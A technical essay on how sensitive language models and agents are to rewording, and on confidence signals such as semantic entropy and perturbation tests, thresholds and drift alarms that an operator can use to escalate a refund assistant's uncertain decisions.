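Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. The word-level column supports this, with Claude Opus 4.5 losing only about one point less than Qwen3-32B. Within each family, the larger models did lose less to word-level changes, but an eightfold increase in parameters reduced the loss by less than two points for Qwen3.

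The word-level changes were also much harsher than ordinary customers' mistakes. By default, each word had a 50 percent chance of getting a typo, so a 20-word request would contain about ten. In tests on two of the open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, which suggests that a single typo would lower it far less. Paraphrases are more like everyday variation, and they lowered accuracy little or not at all for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues caution that a paraphrase by a language model may be easier for other models to process than the original.

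Oddly, ten of the 15 changes lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, including changes as mild as a space around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.19. Such similar losses from such different changes could have a shared cause unrelated to wording, but there is no way to tell with only one run per prompt. The estimates are also imprecise. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for the word-level drop ran from about 4 to 17 points for GPT-5 and from about 4 to 10 for Claude.

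#### How much is scoring?

Romanou and colleagues told each model to put its choice inside an answer tag, and their software read only that tag. Models could reason freely before the tag, so the scoring was less rigid than searching for a letter at the start of a reply. Some of the losses still seem to come from answers the software couldn't read. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.67 percent when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Random guessing would have scored roughly 20 to 25 percent, so many of the model's replies probably contained no option the software could extract.

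In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers excluded questions where extraction failed. Typos, missing function words and extra spaces together still lowered the model's score by 2.79 points when it answered without written reasoning, compared with an average of 5.1 points in the main results. Scoring may account for part of the difference, but the separate test also appears to pool all the questions, which would give more weight to MMLU, by far the largest benchmark.

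In that test, written reasoning reduced Claude's brittleness but did not cure it. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 92.00 to 93.02 percent with reasoning, and the drop in accuracy on the altered questions shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points, or by about 15 percent. A second model that graded the reasoning gave it lower marks on the altered questions, so the changes seem to have disturbed the reasoning as well as the answers.

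#### The variance split

To work out a brittleness score, the within-question share of the variation, take two questions in four wordings each, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The average variance within questions is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. The remaining 0.0625 comes from the difference in difficulty between A and B. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two-thirds.

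Romanou and colleagues put this share at roughly half for most of the open models, and lower but still above a quarter for the commercial models. On MMLU and GPQA, differences within questions made up over half of the variation across models, while difficulty accounted for more of it on the other four benchmarks.

With only one run per wording, these shares are upper bounds. Suppose the model gets question B right half the time regardless of wording. Four single runs could easily produce the same 1, 1, 0, 0, and the calculation would assign all 0.125 to wording even though wording has no effect.

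The share also doesn't measure whether models are outgrowing brittleness. If a model improved from 75 to 99 percent accuracy and wording still accounted for two-thirds of the variance, the share would stay the same. But total variance would fall from 0.1875 to 0.0099, and the variance due to wording from 0.125 to 0.0066. An operator would see far fewer failures from wording, as the optimists predict.

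#### Writing code and solving maths problems

Romanou and colleagues also tested two models on tasks with open-ended answers, with more extreme results. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.20 to 0.92 percent and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.56 to 1.83 percent. The models copied the broken spacing into their code, where a split variable name stops the program from running, so these were real failures rather than scoring errors. But the prompts also contain code, and the researchers had checked only the multiple-choice questions to confirm that the changes preserved the task.

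On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.05 to 20.47 percent. Llama-3.3-70B lost only about 4.5 points to padding and gained nearly 12 from added text. Two models of similar standing can react to the same change in opposite ways, so an operator who switches to a better model needs to repeat the tests.

### Agents that repeat the same task

An agent that takes many steps has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers a multiple-choice question. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, counting GPT-5.2 twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings.

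| Developer | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024), GPT-4o mini (Jul 2024), o1 (Dec 2024), GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025), GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Apr 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku (Mar 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (Oct 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025), Claude Opus 4.7 (Apr 2026) |

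The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web research and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times unchanged, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls".

#### Consistency

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, the consistency score for that task is

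(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, and so do five failures. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2, because five tosses sometimes agree by luck.

Outcome consistency was low to modest for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of runs and the runs are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times. The agents tended to take similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, the time and computing they used also varied considerably.

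Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which seems to count against the idea that scale makes models more stable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The result may also come from the formula, which gives a weak agent a perfect score for a task it fails every time. As a model improves, it starts to succeed occasionally at some tasks it used to always fail, so its consistency can fall until it succeeds at them every time.

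#### Robustness

The researchers measured robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal conditions and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60 to 54 percent scores 0.9. With the cap, chance can push a score below 1 but not above it, so even a perfectly robust agent would often score slightly under 1.

Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed, but the test was easy. The software disrupted 20 percent of calls to outside tools, then retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. According to the published pseudocode, only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) ended in a failure that reached the agent.

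Scores were also high when the researchers changed the format of data and tools. In one example, they renamed the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and changed a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. Changes like these break rigid programs, so the result is good evidence for the optimists. But the refund assistant had a harder task, because its partner's receipt also placed a second, misleading date above the correct one.

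The models differed much more when their instructions were paraphrased. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several had pronounced drops on GAIA. The latest models generally showed modest improvements. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom each allows. A customer-service agent on τ-bench has few valid actions, while a web research agent on GAIA that slightly misreads a question can spend many steps searching for the wrong thing.

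Scoring could also contribute. On τ-bench, an agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state, so the form of its replies can't affect its score. GAIA requires the answer to match a reference, with some allowance for formatting. If Hua and colleagues are right, we would expect larger drops on GAIA. Both explanations may be partly right.

Faulty scoring does not explain the low consistency on τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found that removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

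#### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

A perfect model would also be perfectly reliable, but current agents are far from perfect, and two with equal accuracy can behave very differently. For example, two refund assistants might each get 3 percent of requests wrong. One always fails on handwritten receipts, which the marketplace can send to its staff. The other fails on a different 3 percent of requests each day, so no routing rule can catch its errors.

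Rabanser and colleagues also expect models to keep falling short of perfection, because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve. This part of their reply is weaker for an operator, because refund requests don't become harder when a new model comes out. On a fixed job, successive better models could bring the error rate close to zero. The gap would persist if operators responded to each improvement by giving models harder work, or if the inputs kept changing.

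### Do people change their decisions too?

It may be unfair to expect a model's decisions never to change with wording if trained people's decisions do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 medical students with four models: GPT-4 (March 2023), Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B (April 2024), and Palmyra-Med-70B (2024), which is specialised in medicine. The students and models read descriptions of patients and answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

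The researchers changed the descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient sound more uncertain or more colourful. They also had GPT-4 turn some cases into a conversation between doctor and patient, and then summarise it. Three students read each of the 800 descriptions.

They conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models more, while the conversations and summaries affected the students more. For example, students who read summaries recommended managing at home over 30 percent more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests and other resources about 20 percent less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed.

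The comparison for gender and style depends on a questionable measure. Gourabathina and colleagues used mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the changed one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the changed version, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. Suppose students answer yes to half the cases and never change an answer. Their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible value. A model that answers no to every case in both versions also never changes an answer, but its mutual information is 0, the lowest possible value. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources, so they would have scored low on those two questions even if changes in wording had never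 affected their answers.

For the conversations and summaries, the researchers counted how often answers changed. Near-constant answers make the models look steady by that measure, so the choice of measure partly determines which side seems more brittle.

In the figures for people, a changed answer may only reflect a different reader, because no student saw two versions of the same case, a sensible precaution against memory effects. The students agreed with one another only modestly. If any two of them would disagree on 30 percent of identical cases, the comparison would find a 30 percent change even if wording had no effect. Such disagreement can't easily explain why students who read summaries leaned so consistently toward managing at home. But a summary may leave out symptoms, in which case the students were right to decide differently, and more than the wording had changed.

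People are probably sensitive to how someone presents a case, but the study doesn't establish whether they are more or less sensitive than models. All four models are also at least two years old.

### The measurement that would decide the question

To test whether models are outgrowing brittleness, researchers would need to run each wording of a request more than once, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their judges, and measure the effect of wording by how many requests fail. Suppose an assistant approves a valid refund 90 percent of the time under one wording and 50 percent under another. With equal numbers of runs for each wording, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference between the wordings accounts for 0.04 of this, and variation between identical runs accounts for the other 0.17.

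Rabanser and colleagues have already collected much of the data for this calculation, since each of their tasks has five identical runs and five paraphrases. If an agent succeeds in all five identical runs but only three of the five paraphrases, the wording probably caused the failures. If it succeeds in three of each, noise is enough to explain them. Five runs are too few to show much about a single task, but averaging the difference in success rates over all the tasks would give an estimate for each model.

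The same test would then have to cover successive models from each developer, including those released after Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, the newest in any of these studies. The rewordings should contain mistakes at the rate real users make them, and scoring should depend on the outcome, as it does on τ-bench. Some inputs should use layouts created after the models' training ended, because failures on familiar variations are the easiest to train away. Waiting for better models is a reasonable plan if failures caused by wording and format fall toward zero per thousand requests, even on the new layouts. If they fall only on familiar inputs, the marketplace will still need a way to detect receipts with unfamiliar layouts.

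## The view that a model's own outputs show when it is failing

Relying on a model's own outputs is attractive mainly because it is fast. The marketplace can compute a confidence score as soon as the refund assistant makes each decision, before the first complaints about the new receipts arrive.

These signals also work from the first day of service. The usual alternative is a separate program trained to predict failures from past requests that people have marked right or wrong. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared such programs, trained on 1,000 marked questions, with the average probability of the tokens in a model's answer, which needs no training. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC on hard multiple-choice questions was 0.68 for the token probabilities and 0.66 for the trained programs. On a second set of questions,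 the trained programs fell almost to chance.

All of this assumes that wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities, or more disagreement, than right ones. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) name the assumption about disagreement and provide statistical tests for it. The confidence measures they based on it could outperform the closest competing measures.

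### Signals from a single output

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes and gives each one a probability. Suppose the marketplace had built its assistant this way, with three possible decisions, and two requests came in:

| | Approve | Refuse | Ask for a clearer photo | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
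| Request B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes:

H = −Σ p · ln p

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, when all three classes are equally likely. The nat is the unit for entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. B looks safer than A by margin but riskier by entropy, because A has one strong alternative to approval and B has two weaker ones.

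Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the first standard tests for such signals. They recorded the highest class probability for each test item and used AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores were 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 and 0.87 for two sets of colour images, and 0.82 for film reviews. A measure closely related to entropy gave very similar results. But the probabilities were much too high to take literally. Wrong answers on the digits had an average probability of 86 percent, and random noise got 91 percent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as hard to beat.

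With a language model, the operator has to combine the probabilities of many tokens into one score. The usual choice is the average token log-probability:

(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t, given everything before it)

where T is the number of tokens. Without the division by T, every extra token would lower the score and long answers would always look doubtful. But averaging can hide the one token that matters. Suppose the assistant writes a 20-token answer in which the token that starts the date has a probability of 0.51 and the other 19 have 0.99. The average is −0.043, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.96. Had the date been as certain as the rest, that figure would have been 0.99. An operator who knows where the date will appear does better to read the probability or margin at that token. Averaging the entropy at each position has the same weakness.

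Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, may have found this problem in small models from Google's Gemma family. Average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.65 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 0.43 on artificial chains of arithmetic, where wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than right ones. The researchers suggest that harder sums led to longer working, with many predictable connecting words that raised the average. They have not tested this explanation, and their margin of error doesn't rule out chance.

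*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities also mix doubt about the answer with doubt about its wording. If "bought on 3 May" and "purchased on 3 May" are equally likely, each gets at most half the probability even when the date is certain.

Many companies that rent out models don't reveal these probabilities at all. The operator can then ask for the confidence in words. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared four ways to do this, using four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and three sets of open-ended questions:

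| What the model had to provide | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| An answer in its usual words, with phrases such as "I am not very sure" converted to numbers afterward | 0.70 |
| Reasoning, an answer and a number | 0.72 |
| Two candidate answers, each with a number | 0.75 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", with numbers adding up to 1 | 0.77 |

Wang and Zhang suggest that the last method did best because it makes the model compare rival answers instead of rating one by itself.

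Others have found stated confidence nearly useless. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) asked 16 models for a score along with each answer, and average AUROC on six benchmarks was between 0.49 and 0.54. The models and questions differed between studies, but the wording of the request probably matters too. Training can also give a model a confident or cautious manner that has little to do with how often it is right. An operator should therefore test its exact prompt before relying on the confidence scores.

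### Semantic entropy

Repeating a request can reveal a near tie. With the earlier probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for the two dates, five runs at temperature 1 will all give the same date only about 6 percent of the time. Comparing the text of the answers would exaggerate the disagreement, though, because the assistant can write the same date in many ways.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by measuring disagreement between meanings. The method has four steps:

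1. Run the same request several times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can vary.
2. For each pair of answers, use a language model or a smaller specialised program to judge whether each one entails the other, which means that if one is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Put two answers in the same group only if the entailment holds in both directions.
4. Work out each group's share of the answers and compute the entropy of those shares.

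Suppose that in ten runs the assistant gives the purchase date seven times, the loyalty date twice and the date the shop printed the receipt once. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples so that scores from different sample sizes share a scale from 0 to 1. The split of seven, two and one scores 0.35 on that scale.

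Farquhar and colleagues tested older models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on general knowledge, biology and maths questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording. The standard version weights each answer by its probability. A simpler version, used in the example above, only counts answers and performed about as well, so the method works even when an operator can see only the model's text.

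The method's score depends on how strictly it groups answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the exact day, so the method put these answers in separate groups and the score wrongly indicated uncertainty. Pishehvar and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked for the capital of Australia. The samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, and the entropy rose to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting the short final answer before grouping. The marketplace could likewise compare only the dates, without an entailment program.

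Longer texts need more preparation, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. For each claim, they averaged the semantic entropy of the answers across its questions.

Taking more samples makes a rare alternative more likely to appear. If the assistant picks the wrong date in 10 percent of runs, five samples will miss the error 59 percent of the time and ten will miss it 35 percent of the time. In practice, ten may not be worth the extra computation. On the school maths problems, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79 with three samples, 0.87 with five and 0.86 with ten. Elsewhere in their work, repeating a measurement on the same questions changed AUROC by nearly 0.04, so the difference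 between five and ten is too small to be meaningful.

Later researchers replaced the strict groups with degrees of similarity. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes two such methods, kernel language entropy and semantic nearest neighbor entropy. Wang and Zhang found that both reached an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with 0.76 for semantic entropy. When they asked for a stated confidence with each of five sampled answers, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the confidence within each group, AUROC for the four kinds of stated confidence rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

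These methods don't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If the assistant reads the loyalty date in all ten runs, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten answers were correct. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only arbitrary errors, not consistent ones learned from the training data. Semantic entropy can also perform poorly for reasons that are harder to identify. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it scored 0.70 on one dataset and 0.46, no better than chance, on another.

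### The perturbation test

A perturbation test changes the wording of a request as well as the random draws, whereas rerunning the request changes only the draws. The operator rewrites the request in several ways that keep its meaning, runs each version and measures how far the answers agree. This can reveal an answer that stays stable when the same request is rerun but changes when it is reworded. The test also works at temperature zero, where repeated runs are nearly identical.

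Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence in front of the question instead of rewriting it. For example, a subtraction problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. The sentence had to stay on the topic without giving away anything about the answer. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to altered versions, and scored how little the two sets differed:

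C3 = 1 − (distance between the original answers and the answers after the change)

C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues used a fairly complex distance but found that a simpler one worked about as well. When there are only two possible answers, the distance can be the difference in how often the assistant gives one of them. If it approves a refund in 80 percent of runs on the original request and 50 percent on the altered ones, the distance is 0.3 and C3 is 1 minus that, or 0.7.

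The table shows AUROC averaged over the 16 models. Repeated sampling here means the share of answers that agree.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (SVAMP) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
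| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| School statistics (from MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

C3 did best on every benchmark, though some of the gains are small. It also took 60 answers per question, which would mean 600,000 runs a day for the marketplace. The perturbation method SPUQ, using only five versions of each question, averaged 0.78 in Wang and Zhang's comparison, level with the better repeated-sampling methods. Changing the input seems to add some information, but the advantage is hard to see with the number of runs most operators could pay for.

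Paraphrasing did worse than repeating the original question on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the meaning, since a model's answer should then change too. A language model can also remove what made the input difficult when it paraphrases. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) tested this on ambiguous questions, where a good detector should report high uncertainty. Rewriting by fixed rules, such as replacing words with synonyms, gave an AUROC of 0.71. Free paraphrasing by a language model gave 0.64 and made the answers look more certain than they did without rewriting, probably because the paraphrase left only one reading. Paraphrasing could similarly correct a typo that caused a failure, such as "recieved" in a customer's request.

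Perturbation can also miss failures. An assistant that approves half the time on both the original and altered requests has a distance of 0, so its C3 is a perfect 1. With 30 answers in each set, chance would usually separate the two approval rates by about 10 percentage points, which lowers the score a little. Repeated sampling would detect the even split.

Some wrong answers also stay the same under every change the operator tries. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models got wrong consistently, with or without the added sentence. The refund assistant could have the same problem if it always reads the top date on a receipt. Rewriting the customer's message would never expose that rule. Swapping the two labelled dates would, but someone would have to suspect the layout to choose that test.

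### Comparing cost, access and accuracy

The table counts every model run for one request, including the one that produces the answer. The results come from public benchmarks, most of which probably resemble the models' training data. They exclude tests on deliberately shifted inputs.

| Signal | Model runs | Access needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1 | Class probabilities | 0.82 to 0.97, older classifiers (Hendrycks and Gimpel) |
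| Average token log-probability | 1 | Token probabilities | 0.68 and 0.78 on two datasets (Nguyen) |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text | 0.70 to 0.77 (Wang and Zhang); 0.49 to 0.54 (Wu and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence with five answers | 5 | Text | 0.79 to 0.83 (Wang and Zhang) |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 6 | Text | 0.76 (Wang and Zhang); 0.87 on school maths (Pishehvar and colleagues) |
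| Perturbation, five versions | About 6 | Text | 0.78 (Wang and Zhang) |
| Perturbation with C3 | 60 | Text | 0.60 to 0.92 (Wu and colleagues) |

Comparing AUROC across studies doesn't rank methods fairly, because AUROC also depends on the questions and the model. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, taking five answers instead of one raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.09. SteerConf, which asks for stated confidence under deliberately varied prompts, scored highest at 0.83, but the best averaged version of ordinary stated confidence scored almost the same.

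Combining signals doesn't always help. Nguyen averaged token log-probability with the model's yes-or-no statement of whether it could answer the question, and AUROC for one Qwen model fell from 0.71 to 0.63 because the weaker signal diluted the stronger one. The yes-or-no check was faster, taking 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, while log-probability took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds because the model had to finish its answer first.

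Two approaches try to avoid the extra computation that sampling requires. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state in a single run, so an operator needs access to that state. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a second model to imitate the likely outputs of the first. It reports an average AUROC 18 percent higher than that of the strongest competing methods that use only text, but the operator would probably have to retrain the second model whenever the provider updates the first.

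For receipts that arrive as photographs, the evidence favours sampling several answers from the model and comparing them. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that process images and text, using questions that call for long answers. The models' stated confidence was near chance at identifying wrong answers, while methods that compare the meanings of several answers to the same question did best.

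A high AUROC doesn't by itself justify using a signal, because a simpler measure may do as well. In two runs by Pishehvar and colleagues on artificial arithmetic, semantic entropy scored 0.83 and 0.87. Ranking the same problems by the number of digits and operations, which a simple program can count without using a model, scored 0.84 and 0.83. On the school maths problems, semantic entropy beat a similar measure of difficulty by 0.22, even though the researchers had taken that measure from the worked solutions. The marketplace should check whether the length of a request predicts errors as well as ten samples do. If it does, the marketplace doesn't need the samples.

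### Choosing a threshold

To act on a score, an operator needs a threshold below which it escalates a request. It can choose one from past decisions that people have checked. Suppose the marketplace's staff check 1,000 decisions and find 30 errors, and the marketplace tries three thresholds:

| Escalate below | Decisions sent to staff | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
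| 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 18 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 25 | 5 | 0.7% |

If the staff can review 1,000 of the day's 10,000 requests, the marketplace can use a threshold of 0.8. To keep errors below 1 percent of the decisions the assistant makes alone, it needs a threshold of 0.9 and enough staff for 3,000 reviews.

The marketplace can also compare costs. Suppose a review costs $2, an error costs $30, and the staff are always right. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 80 reviews, which cost $160, and catches ten more errors, which saves $300. Raising it again to 0.9 adds 200 reviews, which cost $400, and catches only seven more errors, which saves $210. The marketplace should therefore stop at 0.8 or test values slightly above it. Escalating a group of requests is worthwhile if its error rate exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, which here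 is 2/30, or about 7 percent.

These estimates are rough because they depend on so few errors. With 5 errors in 700 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.7 percent. An operator that tries many thresholds will also tend to pick one that performed well on that sample by chance, so it should confirm the choice on a second set of checked decisions.

In the same data, using the signal to choose which questions to escalate was only slightly better than choosing at random. Nguyen ranked multiple-choice questions by the small models' average log-probability and sent the least certain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models alone averaged 35.8 percent correct, and Sonnet 78.7 percent. Sending the least certain 40 percent of questions to Sonnet raised accuracy to 55.8 percent. Sending a random 40 percent would have raised it to about 53 percent, so about 17 of the 20 points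 gained came from using a better model and about 3 from choosing the right questions.

An operator with no confirmed errors to learn from can still decide how many ordinary requests to escalate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports results at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images. For the marketplace, that threshold would send about 500 ordinary requests a day to staff. The operator would know this workload in advance, but not how many errors the staff would catch.

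If the marketplace wants to catch a set share of errors, it can use conformal calibration, a method that Pishehvar and colleagues also describe adding to a router. For a target of 90 percent, the marketplace sorts its 30 known errors from lowest confidence to highest, multiplies 31 by 0.9 to get 27.9, and rounds up to 28. It then sets the threshold just above the confidence of the 28th error. If the next error is of the same kind as the other 30, it is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so it has a 28 in 31 chance, or just over 90 percent, of falling below the threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by the partner's new receipt layout, because the 30 known errors come from decisions that staff checked before the layout changed.

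## From uncertain outputs to an alarm about one class of inputs

A confidence threshold picks out single requests for staff to review, but it doesn't show that one shop's receipts have begun to cause trouble. To detect that, the marketplace has to count low-confidence decisions over time and notice when the count rises. It is much more likely to notice if it counts each input class separately.

Suppose the assistant normally has low confidence in 5 percent of its decisions, or 500 a day. Receipts from the partner shop make up 200 of the day's 10,000 requests, so about 10 of the 500 come from that shop. After the shop changes its layout, the assistant has low confidence in 30 percent of the shop's receipts, or 60. If each of n decisions has the same independent chance p of low confidence, the standard deviation of the count is

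√(n · p · (1 − p))

| | Requests | Normal count | Standard deviation | New count | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000 | 500 | 21.8 | 550 | 2.3 |
| Partner's receipts | 200 | 10 | 3.1 | 60 | 16 |

The same 50 extra decisions cause both rises, but ordinary variation among the other 9,800 requests nearly hides them in the daily total. Chance alone produces a rise of 2.3 standard deviations about once every three months, but practically never produces a rise of 16.

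Real counts vary more than the formula predicts, because weekends, sales and holidays change what customers send. An operator should compare the formula's standard deviation with the spread in its own past daily counts before relying on it.

### The price of watching every class

The marketplace didn't know in advance that this shop would be the problem. It would have to watch every shop, and probably every language, product type and range of lengths as well. Suppose that comes to 500 classes, and a class triggers an alarm when its daily count is three standard deviations above normal. In a normal distribution, that happens by chance 0.135 percent of the time, so the marketplace should expect

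500 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.7 false alarms a day

or about five a week. The average is the same if the classes overlap, but the false alarms then tend to come together, because one odd batch of requests can raise the count in several classes.

The problem is worse for small classes. If 500 classes shared the 10,000 requests equally, each would have 20 requests and, on average, one low-confidence decision. Three standard deviations above that average is 3.9, so four would trigger an alarm. The normal approximation is inaccurate for counts this low. The exact binomial chance of four or more is 1.6 percent, which gives about eight false alarms a day across the 500 classes.

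Requiring six low-confidence decisions would cut that to about one false alarm every six days. But a class with 20 inputs a day whose low-confidence rate had risen to 30 percent would then trigger an alarm on only 58 percent of days. For the partner's receipts, a stricter rule would barely weaken detection. Moving from three standard deviations to four raises the threshold from 20 low-confidence decisions to 23, and the new layout produces 60.

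### Three detectors

A daily limit misses small problems that persist. Suppose the new layout had raised the rate among the partner's receipts only from 5 to 8 percent, or about 16 decisions a day. That is two standard deviations above normal, so most days would stay under the limit. A running-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − k)

Here z is the day's count minus the normal count, divided by the standard deviation. The allowance k is usually about 0.5. On normal days z averages zero, so the allowance pulls the sum back toward zero. The chart triggers an alarm when S passes a set level, which is 5 in this example:

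| Day | Low-confidence decisions | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old layout) | 11 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 (new layout) | 16 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 17 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.9 | 5.8 (alarm) |

No single day came near three standard deviations, but the chart triggered an alarm on the fourth day of the new layout.

Counting low-confidence decisions requires a cutoff for what counts as low. A two-sample test avoids that choice by comparing all the recent scores with a set of normal ones. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, F(c) is the share of scores at or below c, and the test looks for the largest gap between the two sets:

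D = max over c of |F recent(c) − F normal(c)|

Suppose 20 percent of normal scores are at or below 0.8, but 56 percent of the last 25 scores (14 of them) are. If that is the largest gap at any score, D is 0.36. With several hundred normal scores for comparison, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The test can also detect a change in the spread of scores when their average stays the same.

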